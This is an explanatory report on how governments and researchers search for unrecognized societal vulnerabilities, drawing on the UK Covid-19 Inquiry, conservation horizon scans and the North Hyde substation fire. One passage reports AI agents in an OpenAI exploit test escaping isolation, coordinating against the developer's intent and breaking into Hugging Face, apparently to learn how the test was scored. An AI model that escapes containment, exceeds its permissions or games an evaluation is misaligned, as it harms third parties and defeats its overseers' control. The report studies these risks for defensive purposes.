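# Finding Unrecognized Societal Vulnerabilities Before Capable AI Systems Exploit Them

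## What an unrecognized societal vulnerability is, and how people look for one

A societal vulnerability is a weakness in something that many people depend on, such as a power grid, a widely used program, a supply chain or a tax law. It is unrecognized when it could cause serious harm but the people who could fix it do not know about it or do not take it seriously. Governments, companies and volunteers look for such weaknesses with expert panels, maps of dependencies, mock attacks and cash rewards for outsiders who report flaws. More recently they have also used AI models, and attackers can use similar models.

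### Vulnerability, threat and hazard

If the latch on a house's back door does not quite catch, the latch is a vulnerability. A burglar who walks down the street trying door handles is a threat, and a storm strong enough to blow the door open is a hazard. The bad latch does no harm until a burglar or a storm comes, and replacing it protects the house from both.

Professionals use the word less consistently. Disaster planners have an official United Nations definition, UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017), which covers any physical, social, economic or environmental condition that makes people, assets or systems more susceptible to hazards. This is broad enough to include poverty. Computer security specialists usually mean a particular flaw that an attacker could exploit or an accident could trigger. The US standards institute NIST lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*.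 One covers only a "known weakness", which would exclude every flaw that nobody has found yet. A broader one covers any feature of design, location or operation that leaves an asset, system or entity open to disruption, destruction or exploitation, so it applies to grids and laws as well as code.

The words *threat* and *hazard* also overlap. NIST's definitions of *threat* cover almost any event that could do damage, including the storm, while PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a UN reference site, counts some human activity among the hazards. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) distinguishes threats, which come from people who mean harm, from accidents and natural hazards. This distinction affects how British officials estimate likelihood. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which explains the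 country's public list of possible emergencies, they estimate the chance of a non-malicious event over five years and a malicious one over two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

### Who knows about the weakness

A societal vulnerability may remain unfixed for three reasons. Nobody may have noticed it. Someone may have noticed it but lack the authority to fix it, and the people with that authority may not have been told. Or those people may know about it but delay because they think an attack is unlikely. An attacker can exploit the vulnerability in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The first case requires looking for the vulnerability, the second requires a way to report it to the people who can fix it, and the third requires giving those people a reason to act.

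Complicated systems often have weaknesses that nobody knows about. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), an essay for the research organization RAND, draws on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that in systems with many tightly linked parts, people find it hard or even impossible to foresee how separate failures will interact. An engineer can inspect every part, find no fault, and still miss a weakness in how the parts combine.

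Other weaknesses are obvious to people who have no authority over them. A hospital may know that a supplier's software is fragile but have no say in how the supplier tests it. Jackson recounts that researchers who studied infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001 used the term "security externality" for cases in which one firm's actions expose others to harm. His example from computing is the CrowdStrike incident, in which one security company's error spread disruption through its customers.

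In other cases, the people responsible know about a weakness but discount it. Jackson calls the exposure of critical infrastructure to cyberattack "a long-recognized problem", and it remains a problem. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite the example of smoking, where decades passed between wide understanding of the harm and measures to reduce it. They give three reasons why a society may not act on a known danger: too few people share the knowledge, institutions lack the money or skill to act, and countries fail to coordinate. People can also take a weakness seriously but underestimate it. The UK government already had the loss of drinking water on its register, but in 2026 it raised the impact score to 5, the highest, after further analysis pointed to much larger effects on essential services than it had expected.

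A flaw can be unknown at first, then worry one junior engineer, and finally reach a committee that notes it and defers action. A better search helps only at the first stage, while the flaw is still unknown.

### Five ways of searching

Horizon scanning is a structured search, usually by expert panels, for early signs of threats and changes. The Cabinet Office says that for the British risk register, officials consult scientists and practitioners, a government department scores each risk, and panels with independent chairs review the scores. The 2026 edition ranks 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, each in its worst plausible version.

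In dependency mapping, operators and officials record which services depend on which others, to find shared points of failure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a dependency that is easy to miss. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

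A red-team exercise is an authorized test in which a team plays the attacker against a real organization or system. The team looks for any way in, watches whether the defenders notice, and reports how far it got.

In a bug bounty, an organization makes a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws within stated rules. The outsiders choose where to look. They send in separate reports over time, some good and some bad, and the organization's staff must sort them.

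AI-assisted discovery uses AI models to find flaws, with or without human checking. The models mostly read code or probe running software, and they produce large numbers of candidate flaws, as in Anthropic's scan of open-source software with its Mythos model.

Panels and maps can cover systems that nobody is allowed to attack as a test, such as a nation's water supply, but their findings remain judgments until something fails. Red teams, bounty hunters and AI models can demonstrate a flaw in practice, which is much stronger evidence. But they can do this only where they have permission, which seldom covers a whole system.

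### What capable AI changes

Until recently, a shortage of skilled people's time limited most of these searches. A program could go unexamined for years because nobody qualified had time to look at it. AI reduces the amount of skilled work needed, for everyone. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents, meaning models that carry out computer tasks on their own, can find previously unknown software flaws, and that Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. They add that the same tools may help malicious actors find and exploit flaws. The UK government also expects AI to make cyberattacks faster and to lower the barrier to entry.

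Making flaws easier to find does not help attackers and defenders equally. A defender has to find a flaw, confirm it, repair it and get the repair installed everywhere, and easier search speeds up only the first step. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has not yet fixed. Small organizations and volunteer projects have the least staff for repairs, so they stand to gain least from many new findings.

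AI agents have already entered real systems without permission. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, agents escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of that AI evaluation nonprofit and a contractor from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they relied for much of the reading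 on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their account of motive deserves more caution than their counts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realize what that activity meant.

No human directed the attack, so it falls between a threat and a hazard. The agents tried one way in after another, as a human attacker would, but nobody had chosen the target. A planner who sorts risks by intent has no obvious category for such an event, and a company listing who might want to attack it would not have included another company's test.

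OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon, but defenders may have some time before then. Bernardi and colleagues observe that widely available systems may lag behind the most advanced ones, and that advanced systems could favor defense if they find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them. Defenders who use this time only to compile a long list of unfixed flaws gain little, and attackers could use the list if they stole it.

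### Two frameworks, and who pays

Bernardi and colleagues also developed one of the main frameworks for preparing a society for AI. Their framework starts from a five-link causal chain: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety policy targets the first two links, for example by limiting what a model will do or who may use it. The researchers expect this to get harder as training costs fall and more groups can build capable models, so they focus on the other three. A society can avoid the harmful use by making it difficult or costly, defend against it so that the attempt fails, or remedy the damage afterwards. For cyberattacks on infrastructure, avoidance might mean international agreements to trace and prosecute attackers, defense might mean AI tools that find and patch flaws,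 and remedy might mean backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

The framework is useful to someone looking for weaknesses because it lists places to look. A town with good defenses against intrusion may have no plan for a week without power, and checking the town against the list reveals that gap. The framework also includes a repeating cycle of identifying and assessing risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and measuring the results. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep that cycle going.

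The framework has no way to find a weakness that nobody has imagined. Planning starts from a threat model, which describes one particular path from an AI system to harm, so someone has to think of the path first. The authors recommend funding new institutions to do work such as "redteaming society for AI vulnerabilities", but they do not explain how an institution would do this.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts indicators for a whole country into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how heavily a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps in the immediate aftermath of a shock, such as the supply of security professionals or how quickly organizations install software patches. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures such as training and security standards. The paper uses "vulnerability"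 as disaster planners do, to mean a general susceptibility rather than a particular flaw.

The authors tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and the cybersecurity workforce. But they could not say whether Australia's results were good enough, because they had no agreed ideal or comparable scores from other countries. Up-to-date figures were often hard to get, and they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. The trial covered only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, at one point in time. They considered adding loss of control over AI but left it out because the available definitions were too undeveloped, so an event like the July break-in would fall outside the trial.

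Such an assessment can point searchers to neglected areas. If a country's hospitals install patches slowly, they are a sensible place to send a red team. But an indicator covers only what someone already thought to measure, and a national average can look healthy even when much of the economy depends on one substation or one volunteer-run program. Neither framework finds specific unknown flaws, so both rely on the five search methods for their inputs.

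Funders have begun to pay for this kind of work. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba reported that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. The program covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The cybersecurity money is to go largely to important organizations that cannot afford strong defenses, which are also the most exposed when vulnerabilities become easy to search for. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a societal resilience team. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four priorities as overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. The team also studies which groups and systems are most at risk and how individual harms could grow into wider crises. It funds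 outside researchers too, through grants that Bengio and colleagues put at up to £200,000 each and £4 million in total. For comparison, they put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024.

### Five questions to ask of any search

Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI risks. Methods of searching for vulnerabilities have a longer record. Readers can compare their results by asking whether the finding was new, whether it was real, what share of the existing flaws the search found, whether anyone fixed what it found, and whether the search itself created danger.

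A finding that is new to the public may already be known to a technician, a spy agency or a criminal, and spy agencies and criminals have reasons to keep quiet. This makes it hard to establish that a finding is new to everyone, so the sensible test is whether it was new to the people able to fix it.

Triage is the work of checking whether a reported flaw is real and judging how serious it is. The usual measure of how many findings are real is the true-positive rate, the share of checked findings that prove to be real. If a team checks 50 reports and 40 are real, the rate is 80 percent. That rate covers only the checked reports, so if the team picked the most promising 50 out of 1,000, the rate among the other 950 is probably lower.

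Recall is the share of existing flaws that a search finds, and it is usually unknowable. Suppose again that a team has found 40 real flaws. If the system contains 50, recall is 80 percent, and if it contains 1,000, recall is 4 percent. The team cannot work out the total from the 40 flaws alone.

Two methods partly solve this problem. Testers can plant flaws in a system and count how many the searchers find. This gives the exact share of planted flaws found, but it is a doubtful guide to the share of natural flaws found, since planted ones may be easier to spot. Or two teams can search the same system separately and compare lists. Say the first team finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40 percent. If it has found the same proportion of all the flaws, the total is 40 divided by 0.4, which is 100. The estimate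 assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the other team. In practice both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, so the lists overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too low and recall look better than it is. Two runs of the same AI model are likely to miss even more of the same flaws than two human teams would.

Even a purpose-built test can leave the total number of exploitable flaws uncertain. ExploitGym, the test behind the July incident, has 898 tasks that each ask a model to exploit a specified flaw. OpenAI says that 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. METR explains that the test includes some impossible tasks because it is not always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. A task may therefore go unsolved because the model is too weak or because the flaw cannot be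 exploited. The total is even harder to establish for a tax code or a national grid, because nobody has a list to start from, experts disagree about what counts as one flaw, and the system changes while they look.

Repairing a vulnerability leaves evidence, but the evidence can mislead. A company may release a fix that half its customers never install, and a ministry may accept a recommendation without funding it. The fair measure of repair is how many of the exposed systems become safer.

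A search can also do damage. A mock attack may knock out the service it tests, and a stolen list of unfixed flaws would save an attacker months of work. Publishing a true finding can help someone cause harm, a risk known as an information hazard. OpenAI's July tests were meant to measure what its models could do to other people's software, and the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the tests, were broken into.

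## Horizon scanning: Britain's risk assessments before Covid-19

A horizon scan turns the opinions of a group of experts into a list. Group discussion can distort that list, because junior members defer to senior ones and people defend a view once they have stated it in front of colleagues. Many scans therefore use some form of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s to combine expert judgments without face-to-face argument.

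Each panel member first consults colleagues and sends the organizers a few candidate issues, such as an odd laboratory result, a new product or a change in a law. The organizers merge the duplicates, and every member scores every issue in private, usually for how much it could matter and how few people know about it. The organizers then circulate the scores and the reasons for them, without names, so members can see where others disagreed with them and why. The panel discusses the issues that scored highest and scores them again in private. The issues with the highest scores in the last round make up the final list.

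Private scoring protects dissenters from pressure, but averaging the scores can still hide their concerns. If one virologist considers an issue alarming and 19 colleagues have never heard of it, its average score will be low, even though an issue that only one person recognizes may be the kind the scan is meant to find. The discussion gives the virologist a chance to persuade the others before they score again.

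Britain's national risk assessment has a similar aim but a less elaborate process. The department responsible for a risk also writes the scenario for it, and before Covid-19 this gave the health department great influence over which diseases the rest of the state prepared for.

### One scenario for each risk

In 2005 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, produced the first National Risk Assessment, a classified document about domestic emergencies over the next five years. A separate National Security Risk Assessment later covered the next 20 years, and the unit merged the two in 2019. The government has published a public version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024) is the fullest account of how the system worked. It is the report on the first module of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired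 by the former judge Baroness Hallett, and draws on more than 200 witness statements and some 18,000 documents.

Officials grouped similar dangers and chose one "reasonable worst-case scenario" to stand for each group. The scenario had to be challenging but plausible, and it had to represent the consequences that planners would face. It also had to be likely enough, which in 2014 and 2016 meant at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. Officials then rated the scenario for likelihood and impact and placed it on a grid. Its position guided how much planning it received.

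The method gives hospitals, police forces and water companies the same numbers to plan against. But one point on a grid has to represent a wide range of possible events. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first briefing put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 percent a year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and the worst case at 750,000 deaths. The 3 percent covers pandemics of any severity, so the yearly chance of one that kills 750,000 people must be lower. According to Hallett's table of past outbreaks, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 228,000 people in the UK, the 1957 pandemic 5,000 and the 1968 pandemic 37,500.

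Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had already reported unease that people might mistake the worst case for a prediction. Lord Sedwill, a former cabinet secretary, told the Inquiry that something similar had slowed the government in early 2020. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, he said the government had concentrated on how likely the worst case was and thought too little about what was likely to happen.

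The assessments contained only two scenarios for human infectious disease, pandemic influenza and an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza.

| Year of assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: other casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
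| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. By June 2023, official figures put UK deaths involving the disease at more than 225,000, over a thousand times the 2019 figure for an emerging disease and a little over a quarter of the figure for influenza. The comparison with influenza is rough, because that scenario assumed no countermeasures and the real deaths occurred despite lockdowns and vaccines. Still, nobody had written a scenario in which a new disease other than influenza spread through the whole population.

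The health department modeled its emerging disease scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Infection without symptoms was not widespread with SARS, so health workers could find the sick, trace their contacts and stop transmission. Covid-19 spread widely among people with no symptoms, and contact tracing that starts from visible illness misses many of them. The department's own expert committee had advised in 2013 that another outbreak was probable, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. The assessments nevertheless gave a definite figure for deaths, and a planner who saw only that figure would not have known how uncertain it was.

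The two scenarios also differed on whether the outbreak could be contained. In the influenza scenario, nothing stopped the virus, so planners prepared to treat the sick and handle the dead. In the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease, basic contact tracing contained the outbreak while it was small. Neither scenario gave planners a reason to build a testing and tracing system for millions of people.

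Between 2008 and 2019 the assessments also stated repeatedly that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but obtained only two health agencies' interim plans, one from 2003 and one from 2014. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

### What two exercises exposed in 2016

In February 2016 health officials met in London for Exercise Alice, a simulated outbreak of MERS, another deadly coronavirus. The scenario opened with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled a real MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They debated whether to rely on voluntary isolation or enforce quarantine, and whether to use hotels. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a diagnostic test with a plan for scaling it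 up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

The health department did not assign the actions to anyone. Its most senior official told the Inquiry that it had partly carried out some of them. It never produced the South Korean paper or the quarantine plan. South Korea had built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and used it in January 2020. In September 2020 the British department acknowledged that studying the Asian response earlier might have helped it start building test systems sooner.

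Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. Over three days, more than 950 people from across government, the health service and six prisons rehearsed the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that had infected up to half the population and was causing 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The report listed 22 detailed lessons. It found that hospitals, social care services and the people who manage the dead could not expand fast enough, that organizations had planned in isolation, and that hospitals intended to move patients into a care system that might not be able to take them. The report concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

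In February 2017, a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza and agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to examine more radical ways of controlling transmission. Hallett found no reference at the meeting to the exercise's main conclusion. The new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then drew up a work plan that omitted all three ideas. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

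By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons remained unfinished. An official told the Inquiry that the government had partly completed eight and had not completed six at all. The government had drafted an emergency bill and done some work on managing excess deaths, but it had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care or updated the 2011 pandemic strategy. Scotland had eight lessons outstanding when Covid-19 arrived, and Wales had seven.

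Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the contingency planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff from pandemic work. But a senior official had warned in August 2017 that the health department was committing too few resources to the pandemic program, and Hallett concludes that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, said Yellowhammer also gave the government about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, and others said it improved knowledge of supply chains and increased stocks of medicines.

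Some of the people who could have acted on the lessons did not know about them. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and other public bodies, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only after another organization went to court in 2020, and it did not learn of Alice until autumn 2022, through the Inquiry. Its chief executive testified that knowing quarantine might be important would have changed local planning.

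### The wrong pandemic, and agreement that nobody tested

Hallett's central finding is that the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic. She accepts that influenza deserved the highest priority, as experts across the Western world advised at the time, but says the assessments were wrong to use one influenza scenario to represent every pandemic. She also criticizes them for neglecting prevention, the knock-on effects of emergencies, the people most at risk, and the practical capacity to respond.

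SARS and MERS had both appeared in the 20 years before Covid-19, so Hallett rejects several departments' description of it as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Her argument benefits from hindsight, since an official in 2016 could have pointed out that each virus had killed fewer than a thousand people. But the assessment only needed to include a coronavirus pandemic among the possibilities, not predict one, and its own experts had said they could not estimate how bad the next outbreak would be.

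Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave the Inquiry a more practical defense. She argued that nobody can plan for everything, so officials used the assessment to decide which general capabilities to build and planned to adapt them in a crisis. Her unit also lacked the staff to develop many pandemic scenarios. Building general capabilities is sensible if the chosen scenario requires the right ones. A scenario in which the virus is already unstoppable does not require mass testing, so in 2020 Britain had no mass testing system to adapt.

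Hallett attributes part of the failure to groupthink, meaning agreement that persists because nobody challenges it. Officials, experts and ministers shared three mistaken beliefs: that the UK was well prepared, that preparing for influenza would be enough for any pandemic, and that measures to suppress a virus needed little thought in advance. The head of Public Health England testified that his agency had never planned for more than a few hundred cases, and that nobody had discussed a mass response with him before Covid-19. International comparisons added to their confidence. Hancock told the Inquiry that officials had assured him the UK was among the best-placed countries in the world.

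The government had already used "challenge groups" of outside experts for its 2014, 2016 and 2019 assessments. But there was evidence that some groups had narrow instructions, and members of one group on behavior had little say over what they examined. Experts in that position can improve the scenarios they are given but have little chance to ask why others are missing.

Hallett therefore recommends regular use of "red teams" from outside government, made up of specialists and of non-specialists who are good at critical thinking. These teams would question evidence and plans, whereas the red team in an exercise plays the attacker. Her best example of useful challenge is from Cygnus, when officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country on the grounds that this would save more lives. He refused, and officials wrote new procedures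 for such decisions. The example shows that an awkward question can be valuable, but not that a red team would have spotted the missing pandemic. A review led by the government's chief scientific adviser had already recommended red teams in 2011.

### Was the fault in the scanning or in the acting?

A defender of the risk assessments could say that they worked. They had ranked a pandemic as the top risk since 2005, and Cygnus showed that the country was not ready. A 2005 Health Protection Agency report on SARS had even described the measures that Britain lacked in 2020. It noted that contact tracing, quarantine and isolation at home had controlled outbreaks without a vaccine or a rapid test, and that a large outbreak in the UK would require many more staff. On this view, Britain's weakness was known, but those in charge discounted it.

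Social care supports this view, because the warnings about it were so clear that a better scan would have added little. Successive exercises identified the same shortage of capacity, and the influenza scenario made it obvious. Health planners in both Scotland and England had listed expanding care capacity as unfinished work, and the shortage remained in 2020.

If the readiness board had completed all 22 Cygnus lessons on time, hospitals and care homes would have had better plans for a surge of patients, which would have helped against Covid-19. But the country would still have had no rehearsed system for mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Cygnus started in the seventh week of its simulated pandemic, when it was too late to stop the virus, and no exercise in any of the four nations simulated a pandemic of anything but influenza.

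The assessments also left out the effects of the response. In 2022 an official board noted that lockdown had partly caused a 25 percent fall in economic output between February and April 2020, and that the government still had no full assessment of the risks of such measures. Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, had written to Hammond in July 2019 that the method did not capture connections between risks well enough. She agreed this was worth exploring, but the pandemic began within months.

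Exercise Alice gives some support to both readings. The participants identified the right measures four years early, and the department failed to act on them. But the assessment put deaths from an emerging disease at about 200, or at most 1,000, and deaths from influenza at 750,000, so an official with too few staff had a documented reason to put influenza first. The faulty scan probably made Alice easier to neglect, but it does not excuse leaving all 12 actions without an owner.

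### What the government has changed

In its formal response of January 2025, the UK Government (2025) said it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations. It had already set up a single committee of ministers for resilience. Hallett had asked it to abolish, for the largest emergencies, the system in which one department leads on each risk. The government declined and instead gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role beside the lead department. According to Civil Service World, it also accepted that planning should not rest on a single scenario.

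In July 2025, the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) described new expert groups on human welfare, behavior, security and essential services that challenge the assumptions behind each risk. Specialists in economics and in vulnerable people were to join them for the round of assessments that began in June 2025. Officials were developing a digital tool for tracing connections between risks, and they planned to start reviewing the whole method late that year. They had also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a trial of a different approach, which compares a broader range of scenarios with the country's capacity to respond.

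These changes address only part of the criticism. The government announced a program of expert advisers in 2023, but Hallett called it too narrow because it covered the assessment of risks and not the strategy, plans and advice that follow. The classified assessment has included more general pandemic scenarios since 2022, but the public register for 2026 still presents each risk in its worst plausible version.

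In its response to the Inquiry's second report, which came out in November 2025, the UK Government said it would report on its commitments through a dashboard. According to the government's page for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024), the public hearings end in March 2026 and further reports are expected until 2027. A dashboard can record that a panel met or a review began, but finding out whether the panels now notice what their predecessors missed requires comparing their lists with later events.

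### A scan whose authors checked the results

Conservation scientists have made such a comparison. In 2009, in the first of a series of annual scans, a group chose 15 new and little-known issues that could greatly affect the world's biodiversity. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced how each issue had since developed in scientific papers and the news media, and examined how much 12 conservation organizations knew about the issues and worked on them.

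*Ten Years On* found that five of the 15 issues had widespread effects, among them microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. So 11 issues, or 73 percent, had at least moderate effects, a respectable result for a list that deliberately avoided well-known problems.

This figure is the list's precision, the share of its issues that turned out to matter. It does not measure recall, because it leaves out important issues that the scan missed. It also does not show how much the panel's scoring contributed. If the panel had rejected 30 other candidates and 22 of those had also become important, their rate would also be 73 percent, and choosing the list at random from all the candidates would have worked as well on average. A fair test would follow the rejected candidates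 for the same ten years and also count the important issues that nobody proposed.

Caution is also warranted because members of the scanning group reviewed their own scan and had to judge what counted as a moderate effect. Papers and news stories measure attention, which the list may have attracted, so an issue can look like a successful forecast partly because the forecasters publicized it. The tenth scan, *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019*, states that it aims to increase research and policy attention to the chosen issues.

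The Covid-19 Inquiry has the opposite limitation. It examined one failure in detail because the consequences were so terrible, and it did not measure how the same assessments performed on floods, power cuts or terrorist attacks. The conservation review follows issues that were on a list and Hallett's report covers one disaster that a list failed to describe, so a reader can't work out from either what share of the important dangers a typical scan finds.

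Conservationists have also found that a good list of priorities does not guarantee action. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, by Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, revisited questions that scientists had compiled in 2008. It used a questionnaire and a literature review to compare how relevant each question was with how much research it had received. Some questions that respondents considered highly relevant, including questions about managing freshwater ecosystems, had been covered by few review articles. The number of reviews is a crude measure of research effort, but the result resembles what happened after Cygnus, on a smaller scale and with far less at stake.

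The British government released its first public analysis of chronic risks, which gradually weaken a country over years, in July 2025. The Cabinet Office lists 26 of these risks under seven themes, including technology and cybersecurity, biosecurity and the economy. It is too early to judge how well officials chose them. Anyone checking in 2035 will also need to know which risks officials considered but left out, so officials would need to keep a record of those now.

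## Dependency mapping: the substation fire that closed Heathrow

Dependency mapping deals with the kind of connections that Britain's risk assessments captured poorly. Engineers or officials usually draw these connections as a dependency graph, in which each service, site or piece of equipment is a node and an arrow runs from each supplier to whatever needs it. An arrow from a power station to a waterworks means that the waterworks needs the power station. If the power station also needs water, a second arrow runs the other way. A planner can follow the arrows to trace a cascading failure, in which one breakdown causes the next. Tang, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Cascade Failures in Interdependent Urban Infrastructure Networks*, give the example of an electricity network that powers traffic lights, so a power cut can disrupt traffic. They note that researchers have studied cascades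 extensively within single networks but have tended to overlook the links between different ones.

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several services at once, although none of them supplies the others. For example, a river may flood the basements of a bank and a clinic on the same street. A dependency graph would have no arrow between the bank and the clinic, so the planner has to add the river to show that both could fail together.

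### Two backups with one supplier

In an invented town with five services, the ambulance dispatch center buys phone lines from two companies so that it can still take calls if one fails.

| Service | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Hospital emergency department | The dispatch center |
| Dispatch center | Redline or Bluewire |
| Redline, a phone company | Tunnel Cable |
| Bluewire, a phone company | Tunnel Cable |
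| Tunnel Cable, which owns the only cable into town | Nothing else on the list |

Suppose each phone company breaks down for reasons of its own on 1 day in 100. If those breakdowns are independent, both companies are down together on 1 day in 10,000, which the dispatch manager may consider safe enough. But suppose Tunnel Cable also fails on 1 day in 500. When it does, both phone companies lose service, the dispatch center stops taking calls, and ambulances stop bringing patients to the hospital. Counting both possibilities, the center loses its phones on about 1 day in 476, 21 times as often as the manager thought.

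Everyone's records in the town are correct. The dispatch manager has contracts with two separate companies. Each phone company knows it rents space on the cable, but may not know its rival does too. Tunnel Cable knows its two customers, but not that the dispatch center relies on one to back up the other. People can see the weakness only when someone puts these records together.

The word "or" in the table matters as much as the shared cable. If the dispatch center used Redline for calls and Bluewire to track its vehicles, it would need both and would be out of action on about 1 day in 46. A graph with plain arrows would look the same in either case, so a useful graph also records whether a service needs all its suppliers or any one of them, how long switching takes, and how long the service can run in the meantime.

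### Physical, cyber, geographic and logical links

*Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) provides the most widely used classification of these links. The paper uses "interdependency" for two-way relationships, but its four categories work equally well for one-way links. Penn State World Campus uses the model to teach students to assess the systems that support health care, and reproduces the original definitions and examples.

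A physical link exists when one service needs material that another produces or carries. A coal-fired power station needs the railroad to deliver coal, and the railroad needs electricity from the power station. A cyber link exists when a service depends on information sent over a network, as power grids and railroads depend on computerized controls. A geographic link exists when a single local event can affect several services because they are close together. For example, damage to a bridge could cut both a power line and a fiber-optic cable attached underneath, even though neither depends on the other.

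The fourth category, logical links, covers every link that does not fit the other three, and usually involves human decisions. For example, when gasoline is cheap, more people drive on vacation and the highways fill up, although nothing in the fuel system physically affects the road.

Logical links are the hardest to map. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, write that assessments rarely include them and that analysts tend to file them under "human factors". Petit and Lewis both worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which helps the US government assess infrastructure. They explain that the field grew out of engineering and security, whereas mapping logical links requires information about budgets, staffing, procedures and management plans. Tracing a cable doesn't show an inspector what a manager would do if it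 failed, so the inspector has to ask the manager.

### How one fire disabled three transformers

North Hyde, an electricity substation in west London, has three very large transformers that reduce the voltage of power from the national transmission network before local networks distribute it. Two normally carry the load while the third stands by. The fullest account of what happened there is the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances electricity supply and demand across Great Britain. The energy secretary and the regulator, Ofgem, commissioned the review. NESO also directs how the transmission network is configured, so it was examining an event in which it had played a part.

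At 11:21 p.m. on March 20, 2025, Transformer 3 failed and caught fire. Transformer 2, which was on standby, took over automatically, and no customer lost power. Twenty-eight minutes later, the fire caused Transformer 1 to shut down. Transformer 2 was more than 30 meters from the others and undamaged, but it was now drawing power through the same circuit as Transformer 1, so it lost its supply too. With all three transformers out, 71,655 homes and businesses lost power.

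Transformers 1 and 3 had a geographic link. Builders put them close together in 1968, before modern standards on spacing and fire barriers, and the wind blew the heat toward Transformer 1's control wiring. Transformers 1 and 2 had a physical link through the shared circuit. The site had one more transformer than it needed, but a single fire could still disable all three.

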